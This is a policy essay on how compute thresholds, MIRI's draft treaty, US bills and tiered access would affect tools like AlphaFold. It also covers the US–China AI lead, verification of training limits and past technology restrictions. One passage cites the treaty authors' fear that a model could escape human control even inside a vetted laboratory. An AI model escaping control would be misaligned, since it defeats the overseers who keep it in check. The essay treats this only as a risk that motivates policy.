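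Outsiders can estimate the number of calculations used in training by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the training time, then taking 30 to 40% of the result, because chips in large training runs typically reach only that share of their top speed. AlphaFold 2 trained for eleven days on 128 processor cores, which could have done at most 7.5 × 10^21 calculations in that time, so the real number was probably 2 to 3 × 10^21. AlphaFold 3 trained for about 20 days on 256 of Nvidia's A100 chips, or roughly 4 to 6 × 10^22 calculations.

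The strictest limits in the table below come from a draft treaty between the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop companies from building AI much smarter than people.

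| Calculations used in training | Example | Limit at the bottom of this range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 to 10^21 | RoseTTAFold (at most 3.7 × 10^20) | None |
| 10^21 to 10^22 | AlphaFold 2 (about 3 × 10^21) | None |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | AlphaFold 3 (about 5 × 10^22) | MIRI's draft treaty: inspectors must approve the training |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | xTrimoPGLM-100B (about 6 × 10^23) | 2023 US order, since revoked: developers of biological models must report |
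| 10^24 to 10^25 | ESM3 (just over 10^24) | MIRI's draft treaty: ban |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | EU AI Act: extra duties for general-purpose models |
| Over 10^26 | Grok-3 (about 4.6 × 10^26) | California's frontier AI law; 2023 US order, since revoked |

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok-3, both general-purpose models, come from *Compute-intensive models*, a table kept by the research group Epoch AI. Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10^26 calculations, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would have done so by the start of 2027. AlphaFold 2 would have needed more than 30,000 times as much computing to reach 10^26, and AlphaFold 3 about 2,000 times as much.

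Future AlphaFold-style tools will use more computing, but probably not enough to reach that limit soon. Epoch AI found that the computing used to train the largest specialised protein models has recently grown about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a successor to AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, would pass 10^26 around 2034. The growth rate is very uncertain because it comes from only a few models. At the top of Epoch AI's range, 7.4-fold a year, the date would be 2028. There may also be little reason to keep scaling, since Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* concludes that a lack of good data limits biological models more than a lack of computing does.

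The European Union has the lowest limit now in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. AlphaFold does one kind of task, so this rule would not cover it even if a future version passed the limit. The Act also exempts models made "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", though a company selling predictions to drug makers might not qualify.

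Biological models with broader abilities are a harder case. ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, works with a protein's sequence, structure and function together. Biohub's *ESM3* puts its training compute at just over 10^24 calculations, about a tenth of the European threshold. But *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still designate it, because the law allows other criteria and lists biological sequences as one relevant type of data.

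### Bans on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement begins, "Innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", and the ban it proposes would not cover AlphaFold. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while AlphaFold outperforms humans only at predicting protein structures.

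In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) had already argued at greater length for building tools instead of general AI. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, would "close the Gates" to superintelligence and uncontrollable general AI, "but do build many other forms of AI". Hard global limits would hold AI's general capability at about the human level, but Aguirre thinks they "would still leave plenty of room" for a huge industry serving human needs.

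To enforce such a ban, inspectors need to recognise dangerous training before it finishes. MIRI's draft treaty uses the amount of compute as the test, so it also affects some scientific tools that nobody thinks are superintelligent.

The treaty would not restrict AlphaFold 2. It would let anyone train a model without permission using up to 10^22 calculations, which is more than AlphaFold 2 needed. Groups of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in monitored data centres, but AlphaFold 2's processors had the power of about eight.

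To train AlphaFold 3, its developers would have had to open their code and data to review and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Under the treaty, training without that permission would have created a presumption that they were trying to build superintelligence. They would also have been limited to AI techniques on an approved list. This might be the biggest obstacle for science, because AlphaFold 3 owed much of its success to a new network design. ESM3, which took just over 10^24 calculations to train, would have been banned.

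The draft treaty's technical body could make exceptions for "medical technology" and other activities it considered safe, even above the 10^24 limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the separate restrictions on AI research would permit "narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery, and industrial automation". But even where research on a narrow tool was permitted, training a large one would still require approval, and either the United States or China could veto an exception. Biologists in each country might therefore need the other's consent to train their next big model.

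The limits could also become stricter. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year to about a third of the previous year's level. If officials lowered the thresholds at that pace, within two years training another AlphaFold 2 would require approval. The draft tries to avoid this by restricting research that makes general-purpose training more efficient, but MIRI expects the thresholds to need updating.

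### Testing and approval before release

Three proposals in the US Congress would regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. None had become law by early December 2026.

Under Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, any developer that trained a model past a compute threshold would immediately have to publish safety information and report incidents, even if it had no revenue, according to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The roughly five largest companies would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continually. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* gives the threshold in an earlier draft bill, the Great American AI Act, as 10^26. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says that draft targets "the most advanced, powerful, general-purpose AI models available".

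According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new official in the Commerce Department could raise the Act's threshold. That would leave AlphaFold even further below it. Google would very probably be among the companies with the most duties under the Act, but because of Gemini rather than AlphaFold.

The other two proposals are tougher. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, describes all three as proposals on frontier AI. AlphaFold would not need an exemption from such a law unless the law's final definitions were much broader than the term "frontier AI" suggests.

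### Rules written for biology

President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a separate, much lower reporting threshold for biology. Developers who used more than 10^23 calculations to train a model on "primarily biological sequence data" had to tell the government and describe their safety tests and security measures, but they did not need permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AlphaFold 2 was far below the threshold, and AlphaFold 3 was probably at about half of it. At the recent rate of growth, a successor would have passed it within about a year.

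The limit also had a large gap. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that a general-purpose model trained with 10^25 calculations could have learned from all roughly seven billion known protein sequences without its developer having to report it. The sequences would have made up only about a seventh of its training data, so the model would not have been trained primarily on biological data, and its training would have fallen well below the general limit of 10^26 calculations. This gap would matter more today because the latest Claude models can continue the sequences of little-studied proteins.

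Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotechnology company developed xTrimoPGLM-100B, the only model that Epoch AI found above the biological limit. An American order probably could not make them report it.

A limit low enough to cover RoseTTAFold, an open-source tool that predicts protein structures, would also apply to a great many university laboratories. Training RoseTTAFold took at most 3.7 × 10^20 calculations, about 270 times fewer than the 2023 limit. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) put the cost at about $10,000 and judged compute limits impractical for such tools.

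Researchers who worry about biological misuse have therefore looked at controlling who can use a model. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, begins with access controls. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls them the most consequential safeguard because they determine whether developers can enforce the others. If anyone can download a model, someone can retrain it to remove its protections.

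Proposed restrictions could reach AlphaFold, depending on their wording. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* counts AlphaFold 2 as a biological tool, but it singles out design tools, which could help someone create a new virus. A rule limited to design tools would seem to exclude structure prediction. But protein designers often run AlphaFold to check whether a new protein is likely to fold as intended, so a regulator would have to decide whether a component of a design system counts as a design tool.

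It is too late to restrict AlphaFold 2, since anyone can already download it. AlphaFold 3 has been somewhat restricted from the start. Researchers must apply to Google DeepMind for the trained model, which it grants at its "sole discretion", and its free server is for non-commercial use only. These rules probably have at least as much to do with business as with safety, because Google Cloud offers the model to companies for commercial use (*AlphaFold 3*). They have also done little to keep others from having the capability, since other groups have built their own versions.

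Most other biological models have fewer controls than AlphaFold 3. Epoch AI catalogued 1,196 released since September 2024, including some general-purpose models, and found documented safeguards for only 3.2%. About one in five was adapted from an existing model. Because so few have safeguards, a broad access rule would change the way much of the field works. Much of the burden would fall on universities, which build most of the models. A training threshold of 10^26 operations would affect none of the specialised models.

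Restrictions on data would probably do less harm to research. Developers left sequences from certain viruses and other pathogens out of the training data for Evo 2, a large DNA model, and the open version of ESM3. Viral proteins make up only about 2% of UniProtKB, one of the main protein databases, so a structure predictor trained without the most dangerous ones could still handle nearly all other proteins. But it might do worse on proteins from related viruses, whose structures vaccine researchers need.

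### Would exempting narrow tools protect the gains?

Even if every restriction exempted AlphaFold, science could still lose a great deal, because an exemption for narrow tools would not protect any of the work that general-purpose models do, including the mathematical proofs of 2026.

If MIRI's draft treaty had taken effect when MIRI published it in November 2025, laboratories could have kept improving AlphaFold 2, and everyone could have kept using the general-purpose models of the time. But training GPT-4, released in 2023, had already taken about 20 times as many calculations as the treaty would allow. The models behind the proofs of 2026 almost certainly took far more, so nobody could have trained them. Scher and colleagues list "beneficial AI capabilities" and the American lead in AI among the things the agreement would give up, but they think the danger of superintelligence justifies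 the loss.

Slower progress in general-purpose models would also hold back narrow tools. Under the treaty, scientists could still use models like Claude to speed up biological software, but those models would no longer improve much.

The share of the gains that an exemption protects can fall even while the amount it protects rises. Suppose narrow tools now provide 40 units of benefit a year and general-purpose models 60, and that in five years the figures would be 60 and 240. The protected share would fall from 40% to 20%, although narrow tools would be providing half as much again as before. The possible loss from stopping general-purpose models would have quadrupled. (Nobody has measured the real shares, but scientists still use specialised models heavily, so the protected part is probably not small today.)

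Supporters of Aguirre's approach can answer that developers would build more narrow tools if they could not build general ones. Narrow tools have worked in some fields. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a system for proving mathematical statements in formal language, helped reach the silver medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But its developers used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems into that language for training, so even this specialised system relied on a general-purpose model. Many sciences also lack the clean data and clear tests that made AlphaFold possible. Narrow tools could probably replace some of the lost gains, but they seem unlikely to replace most of them.

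The objection is much weaker against rules that let companies keep developing general-purpose models. Reporting an incident or publishing a safety plan takes staff time, but it does not prevent a discovery. How much an approval rule slows research depends on whether the reviews hold up the next model. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and each review takes one month. If the company can train the next model during the review, scientists get each model a month late, but the delay never grows. If it has to wait, each model takes four months, so scientists get nine new models in three years instead of twelve. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit the growth of capabilities could slow research more than reporting or approval rules, depending on how strictly the government used it.

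Tiered access is meant to reduce misuse while keeping the benefits. Developers give the public a version of a model with strong safeguards and give vetted users a version with fewer. For example, in November 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This has little effect on mathematicians, because the safeguards rarely concern mathematics, and the main burden on an approved biology laboratory is the time it takes to apply.

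Some scientists would still lose access. Self-taught researchers, like the two Turkish undergraduates who learned from AlphaFold tutorials, might not pass a vetting process designed for organisations. Governments could also use tiered access to exclude foreign scientists for reasons unrelated to safety. Tiered access works only while the developer controls the model. Among the most capable general-purpose models with documented safeguards, 62% have access restrictions, but an open-weight model of similar ability would let anyone avoid those restrictions.

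Tiered access also does not address the main worry behind MIRI's treaty. Vetting helps if the danger comes from a model's users, but Scher and colleagues mainly fear that the model itself could escape human control, which could happen even in a vetted laboratory.

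## Would rivals gain if one country held back?

AlphaFold 3 offers a rough test, because Google DeepMind restricted access to it for six months. When the company described the program in *Nature* in May 2024, it released neither the code nor the trained weights, and outsiders could use it only through a website. The company said this balanced access for research against its commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which quotes *Nature*. Scientists objected that they couldn't reproduce the work, and DeepMind promised to open the program within half a year. It released the code on 11 November (Goddard 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*).

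### How long AlphaFold 3 stayed ahead

By then several other groups had built their own versions. Baidu, the Chinese search company, released HelixFold3 for academic use at the end of August 2024, less than four months after the *Nature* paper. The American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 on 9 September, after what its *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) calls "a few months of intense work". The MIT group behind Boltz released Boltz-1 in November. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, had a similar model by the time DeepMind released its code, according to McKay's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia*. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) dates the public release of ByteDance's model, Protenix, to January 2025.

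The developers said their models roughly matched AlphaFold 3. Baidu called HelixFold3's accuracy comparable, and Chai Discovery reported a success rate one percentage point higher than AlphaFold 3's at fitting small molecules to proteins. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, found that most differences between Boltz-1 and AlphaFold 3 were within the margin of error, although Boltz-1 used about a quarter as much computing for training.

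In 2025, AlphaFold 3 led on most tasks in *FoldBench*, a broader test of 1,522 molecular assemblies. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* attributes the remaining gap partly to technical settings that AlphaFold 3's creators knew but never wrote down. The FoldBench scores in the middle rows below come from *IntFold* (2025), a report by the makers of another rival model.

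| Test | AlphaFold 3 | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Small molecules, September 2024 | 76% | Chai-1: 77% |
| Pairs of proteins, July 2025 | 72.9% | Chai-1: 68.5% |
| Small molecules, July 2025 | 64.9% | Boltz-1: 55.0% |
| Antibodies, November 2026 | 53.5% | Protenix-v2: 60.5% |

The last row comes from *Beyond AlphaFold 3* (2026), in which Ramon, Cheruku and colleagues at Imperial College London and Cambridge tested five models on 200 antibodies attached to their targets. The best, an open model called OpenDDE, got 64% right. All five had learned from experimental structures released by September 2021, so newer laboratory data can't explain why AlphaFold 3 fell behind. ByteDance dates the change earlier, saying on its *Protenix* project page that the version it released in February 2026 beat AlphaFold 3 across a range of tests with the same data cutoff, model size and computing budget for each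 prediction.

Withholding the code therefore gave DeepMind a clear lead for about four months, and an edge on the harder tasks for perhaps 21 months. If Google had then stopped working on the subject, biologists in China would still have had the tool, and Chinese companies would have kept improving it. But the groups that caught up had a published design to work from, and ByteDance calls Protenix a "reproduction of AlphaFold 3". If DeepMind had stopped in 2023 instead, those groups would have had no AlphaFold 3 design to copy. AlphaFold 3 is therefore good evidence of how fast rivals can copy a tool, but much weaker evidence of how soon they would have invented it.

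### What a pause does to an eight-month lead

If the United States were eight months ahead of China in AI and both countries were advancing at the same speed, the effect of a US restriction would depend on how long it lasted, how much it slowed the work and whether China imposed one too.

| American restriction | China's response | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Carries on | 8 months |
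| Three-month pause | Carries on | 5 months |
| Rule that slows work by 1% for two years | Carries on | 8 months less a week |
| Three-month pause | Pauses too | 8 months |

The week is 1% of 24 months (0.24 months, or about seven days). In this example, the pause loses more than twelve times as much time as the reporting rule, though people often discuss the two as if they were the same kind of sacrifice.

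A country that is ahead can choose to give up part of its lead to work on safety. With an eight-month lead, the United States could pause for three months and still be five months ahead, but if its lead were only two months, the same pause would put it a month behind.

The table assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on what American laboratories do. But if Chinese laboratories copy some of their progress, they have less to copy when the Americans slow down. Suppose China's progress each month, measured in months of normal American progress, is

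0.6 + 0.05 × (American lead in months)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, Chinese researchers achieve 0.6 by themselves. The rest comes from copying, which is easier when there is more to copy. When China is eight months behind, copying adds 0.4, which brings the total to 1, so China keeps pace but never catches up.

If the United States pauses alone for three months, China advances by 1 month, then 0.95, then 0.90, as it runs out of things to copy. The American lead falls to 5.1 months, hardly better than in the earlier case. The larger difference comes after the pause. China is by then advancing at only 0.86 of the American speed, so the lead starts to grow again and reaches about six and a half months a year later. If the United States stopped for good, China would draw level after ten months instead of eight, and from then on it would advance at 60% of its old speed.

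Copying also limits the damage from a small permanent slowdown. A rule that made American work 1% slower for ever would eventually cut the lead from 8 months to 7.8, where it would stay. If the rival copied nothing, the loss would grow by more than three days every year.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Eight months is close to the usual estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. These figures cover only released models. American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so their true lead may be longer, unless Chinese laboratories are holding back just as much.

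The lead in computing power is larger. Scott Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, put it at ten to one and thought this amounted to a lead of one to two years. Epoch AI found a smaller ratio in 2025, about five to one. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in its data on AI supercomputers and China had 15%, though the data covered only part of the world's total.

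Alexander also cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. These ratios imply that, with smuggling, about two thirds of China's new computing power would come from smuggled chips.

If ten times the computing gives a lead of one to two years, it is a little odd that Chinese models are only about seven months behind. Copying is one likely explanation. Another is that American companies use much of their computing to serve customers rather than train models.

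### The price of safety testing

Alexander mainly argues that the safety rules under discussion in 2025 would cost too little to affect this lead. Under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal, the largest companies would mostly have to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone hack infrastructure or build biological weapons. Alexander estimated that two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already ran similar tests for $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company doing the same work and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about a thousandth to the cost.

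That figure depends heavily on the guess about GPT-6's training cost. If a training run cost $1 billion, the same tests would add 2.5% to it. A fixed cost also burdens a small company more than a large one, although these bills mainly targeted the largest.

People at AI laboratories raised a different objection with Alexander, saying that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay. They suggested a total of about 1% of training costs. He accepts this and adds perhaps another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location. He calculates that both together would reduce America's tenfold advantage in computing only to about 9.8, which he converts to a loss of three to six days.

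Activists who win the first round might ask for more. Alexander concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten such burdens. Ten rules that each raised costs by 10% would multiply them by 2.6. On his scale, that is worth five to ten months, which is most or all of an eight-month lead. His conclusion holds for the rules whose cost he estimated, but he doesn't claim it would hold for every amount of regulation.

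Delay is the hardest part to estimate. A budget for safety tests would not have included the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's latest models in June 2026, for example. But withdrawing a finished model doesn't stop researchers from working on the next one, so the shutdown probably reduced America's technical lead by much less than 18 days.

Alexander thinks other policies matter far more. The Institute for Progress calculated that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage in computing to about two to one. A drop from ten to one to two to one would shorten the American lead by eight to 17 months on the same scale. He also worries about rules on using AI, such as a Colorado law that would have required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their systems for discrimination every year. China hopes to win by putting AI into factories and drones sooner, so rules that discourage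 ordinary organisations from adopting AI could do more harm than tests at a few rich companies. This fits the theory that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it.

Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that transmit their location would be harder to smuggle. In the copying example, if better security reduced what China copied each month from 5% of the lead to 4%, the lead would grow from eight months to ten, which would outweigh a 1% slowdown many times over.

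Chinese companies also face regulation, and since August 2023 many public chatbots in China have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government. These rules are largely about political content, but complying with them still takes time and staff. An American rule reduces the American lead only to the extent that it burdens American companies more than existing rules burden Chinese companies.

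### Can anyone win?

A country gives up little by slowing down if it can't keep a lead anyway. In the Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI has no finish line and that its discoveries spread too quickly for anyone to win.

Their best example is o1, which OpenAI used in September 2024 to show that AI gives better answers if it reasons at length first. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but competitors learned from its release that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same kind, R1. Companies also copy by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

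Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often speeds up competitors instead of leaving them behind. The copying example supports only part of this conclusion. If the United States worked 10% faster, China would eventually work 10% faster too, but the American lead would first grow from eight months to ten and stay there. A country can therefore keep a modest lead over a rival that copies constantly, even if it can't keep widening it. The record since 2023 looks more like a lasting modest lead than one that keeps disappearing.

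They also accept that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced chips. These depend on factories, huge investments and skills that nobody can learn from a paper. AI needs both kinds of knowledge, so a lead in models may last months while a lead in chips lasts years.

The argument is weakest if AI can rapidly improve itself. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. If that forecast is wrong, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. They reply that racing to build a self-improving system before anyone can control it would be reckless, whoever got there first.

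Their advice is less radical than their title suggests. They think an American lead is worth protecting, but want the government to weigh its benefits against the risks, as it does for medicines and cars.

### Would China keep an agreement?

A mutual pause would in theory preserve the whole lead, but Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would not comply. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July 2026 analysis for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they write that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own companies did not. They add that China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else while it sped up. They compare such noncompliance to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations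 of arms control agreements.

The difference between the American and Chinese legal systems is a serious problem. An American company that broke a treaty would risk lawsuits, leaks to newspapers and questions from Congress. A Chinese company that broke it on the government's orders would face few of these risks. But the argument assumes that China intends to cheat, and the evidence for that is its trade record and the history of other dictatorships. An honest mutual pause would hold China in second place, so its interest in one could mean that it plans to cheat. It could also mean that China expects to fall further behind without an agreement, or that it fears the technology.

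Dodge and Hochberg think meaningful verification would be almost impossible because inspectors can't count AI as they can weapons, and the same model can write a legal brief and help design a protein. (Their article discloses that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this point, though they edited it.) They would rather the United States move as fast as it can and deny China chips, chipmaking tools and access to American data centres.

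This alternative needs some of the same abilities as checking a treaty. To deny China chips, the United States has to track where chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe how badly it does so now. In 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. If the government could close these gaps, it could also check a treaty much more effectively. It would still need China's consent to see inside Chinese data centres, and a treaty would have to provide that consent.

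### Two kinds of dilemma

Even if both countries would be safer with a pause, each may have a reason to break it. Some invented scores show how this depends on what a country expects to gain by racing alone:

| Invented scores for one country | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Coordination problem | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

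In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both therefore race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 if they had held back. Trust doesn't help, because a country that was certain its rival would hold back would still want to race.

In a coordination problem, a country does best to hold back if its rival does, and it races only because it fears that the rival will race. With the scores above, holding back is the better choice if a country thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

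Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem depends largely on how dangerous the technology is to whoever builds it. If the first country to build superintelligence could control it and use it to dominate the other, each country would do best by racing while the other held back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the first country would probably lose control of it, winning would be a disaster for the winner too, and the two countries would have a coordination problem. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman take the second view in *The Manhattan Trap* and call the situation a trust dilemma.

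Each country's behaviour depends on what its leaders believe. Alexander thinks China's leaders don't expect superintelligence, because otherwise they would not accept being one or two years behind. If he is right, they may see little danger in racing and therefore little reason to stop. Each side's beliefs can also affect the other's. Arbel and Tokson warn of a security dilemma, in which each side invests to protect itself, the other sees this as a threat, and both end up less safe. But Alexander suggests that if the United States took the danger seriously, Chinese officials who want more caution might find it easier to make their case.

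AlphaFold-style tools mostly don't create either kind of dilemma. A Chinese laboratory that predicts a protein's structure takes nothing from an American one, and may help it by publishing the result. Each country does best if both build the tools, except where a tool could help someone make a biological weapon.

### What inspectors would have to find

In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance isn't enough to sustain an agreement, because each side must also expect to lose by cheating. Suppose a country scores 3 by keeping the agreement, 4 by cheating undetected, and 2 if the other side discovers the cheating and starts racing too. Cheating then scores less on average than keeping the agreement if the chance of detection is above 50%. A coordination problem is easier to solve, since inspections only have to convince each side that the other is probably keeping its word.

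The difficulty of detection depends on the size of the forbidden training run. In training, Nvidia's H100 chip typically manages about 3.5 × 10^14 calculations a second. This gives a rough idea of how many chips a cheat would have to hide:

| Training run | Calculations | H100 chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | About 5 × 10^22 | 17 |
| Level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training | 10^24 | 330 |
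| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10^25 | 6,600 |
| Threshold in California's law | 10^26 | 33,000 |

With cooling, 33,000 of these chips would use roughly as much electricity as 38,000 American homes. Satellites could probably find the building that housed them, and electricity records could help confirm what it was. Seventeen chips would use about as much as 20 homes and could sit in an ordinary office. Countries might therefore be able to check compliance with an agreement to limit the largest models, but they would have almost no hope of checking one to stop tools like AlphaFold 3.

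Inspectors would also have to count chips before anyone hid them. If smuggled chips make up two thirds of China's new computing power, inspectors who relied on sales records alone would miss most of it. A violator could also divide the work among several smaller sites, though it would run less efficiently.

Inspectors must find a data centre and also know what its chips are doing. A treaty might allow companies to run old models but not to train new ones, and running and training can look alike. In one common kind of training, a model attempts huge numbers of problems and learns from the results, so the chips spend much of their time running the model. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to records or software that companies regard as secret, or special equipment attached to the chips. Each country would also worry that the other's inspectors were spies.

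Some kinds of cheating need little hardware. A thief could carry a stolen model on a few disks, and researchers could look for more efficient training methods on small clusters. If they cut the calculations needed for training to a tenth, a model that once needed 33,000 chips would need 3,300.

Inspectors would have to detect cheating in time, but the leading country could tolerate a longer delay. If China broke a mutual pause and the United States took five months to find out, an eight-month US lead would shrink to about three months. If the United States cheated and China took just as long to notice, China would be 13 months behind. On these figures, China would have more reason to insist on fast inspections.

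## What did earlier restrictions on technology cost?

Governments and scientists have restricted promising technologies before, and those cases give some evidence of what is lost. In five older cases and two AI cases from 2026, the losses ranged from a large share of an export market to almost nothing.

| What was restricted | What was lost | Who gained | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite exports (US, 1999) | $21 billion in sales over ten years, by an industry estimate | European manufacturers, later China's | Mostly, in 2014 |
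| Encryption exports (US, 1990s) | Unknown; an industry forecast put it at $60 billion in one year | Foreign security companies | Mostly, in 2000 |
| Federal money for stem-cell research (US, 2001) | 35 to 40% of expected research at first | Laboratories abroad | Yes, in 2009 |
| Biological weapons (US, 1969) | A weapon the army had little use for | The Soviet Union gained a secret arsenal | No |
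| Some genetic engineering (worldwide, 1974) | About seven months of certain experiments | No country | Yes, in 1975, when safety rules replaced it |
| Anthropic's two best models (US, June 2026) | Perhaps $300 million in sales | No clear winner | Yes, after 18 days |
| Some of OpenAI's training (August and September 2026) | Up to 25 days of the affected work | Unknown | Yes, apart from new safeguards |

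### Satellites

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after launch. American engineers helped investigate the crash, and Congress feared that their advice had improved China's missiles. In 1998 Congress reclassified all satellites and satellite parts as weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. After the State Department took over licensing in March 1999, American companies needed arms-export approval to sell a television satellite, even to an ally.

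American satellite manufacturers quickly lost market share. Satellite Today (2000) reports that they won 75% of contracts for large commercial communications satellites between 1995 and 1999, but only 38% in the first seven months of 2000. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) cites a trade association's figure of 45% for late 2000. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR Free* gives a lower figure for the earlier share, 63% for 1996 to 1998. Buyers order only two or three dozen of these satellites a year, so a handful of contracts can move the share by 20 percentage points.

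US export controls on satellites cost American companies some sales. The Space Review reports that in 2003 the satellite operator Arabsat chose the European company Astrium over its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also turned to Astrium after tiring of the paperwork. Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, said in 2010 that some European manufacturers advertised their satellites as free of American export controls.

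But other things changed at the same time. The euro lost about 30% of its value against the dollar between January 1999 and October 2000, which let European companies cut their dollar prices without earning less in euros. The whole market also shrank, with worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue falling from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, according to Satellite Today. American rules can hardly explain that fall, since buyers put off by them could order from Europe.

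The Aerospace Industries Association estimated that the United States lost $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, and about 9,000 jobs a year, according to Breaking Defense. The loss to the economy was probably much smaller. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains that the value a country loses is usually a fraction of the lost sales, because the people and materials can produce something else. If a company loses a $200 million satellite order that would have taken $170 million of labour and parts, and those could be used equally well elsewhere, the economy loses $30 million. At that ratio, $21 billion in lost sales becomes about $3 billion. However, specialist engineers may not find equally good work, and the calculation leaves out any harm to future innovation.

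The controls did not stop China from building satellites. According to The Space Review, China developed its own design, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela, which were wary of American export policy. The Nigerian satellite failed in orbit after 18 months. Keeping American know-how out of Chinese rockets may still have helped security, but nobody has measured by how much.

Congress allowed the president to relax the rules in 2013, and the government took most commercial satellites off the weapons list the next year, though sales to China remained illegal. The damage to the wider industry was not permanent. The American company SpaceX now operates more than half of the world's working satellites. But it builds most of them for its own network, so its success isn't evidence that the older manufacturers won back their foreign customers.

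### Encryption

For most of the 1990s the United States also treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying possible keys on about 250 networked computers. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that the controls were partly meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, where it would have made spying harder.

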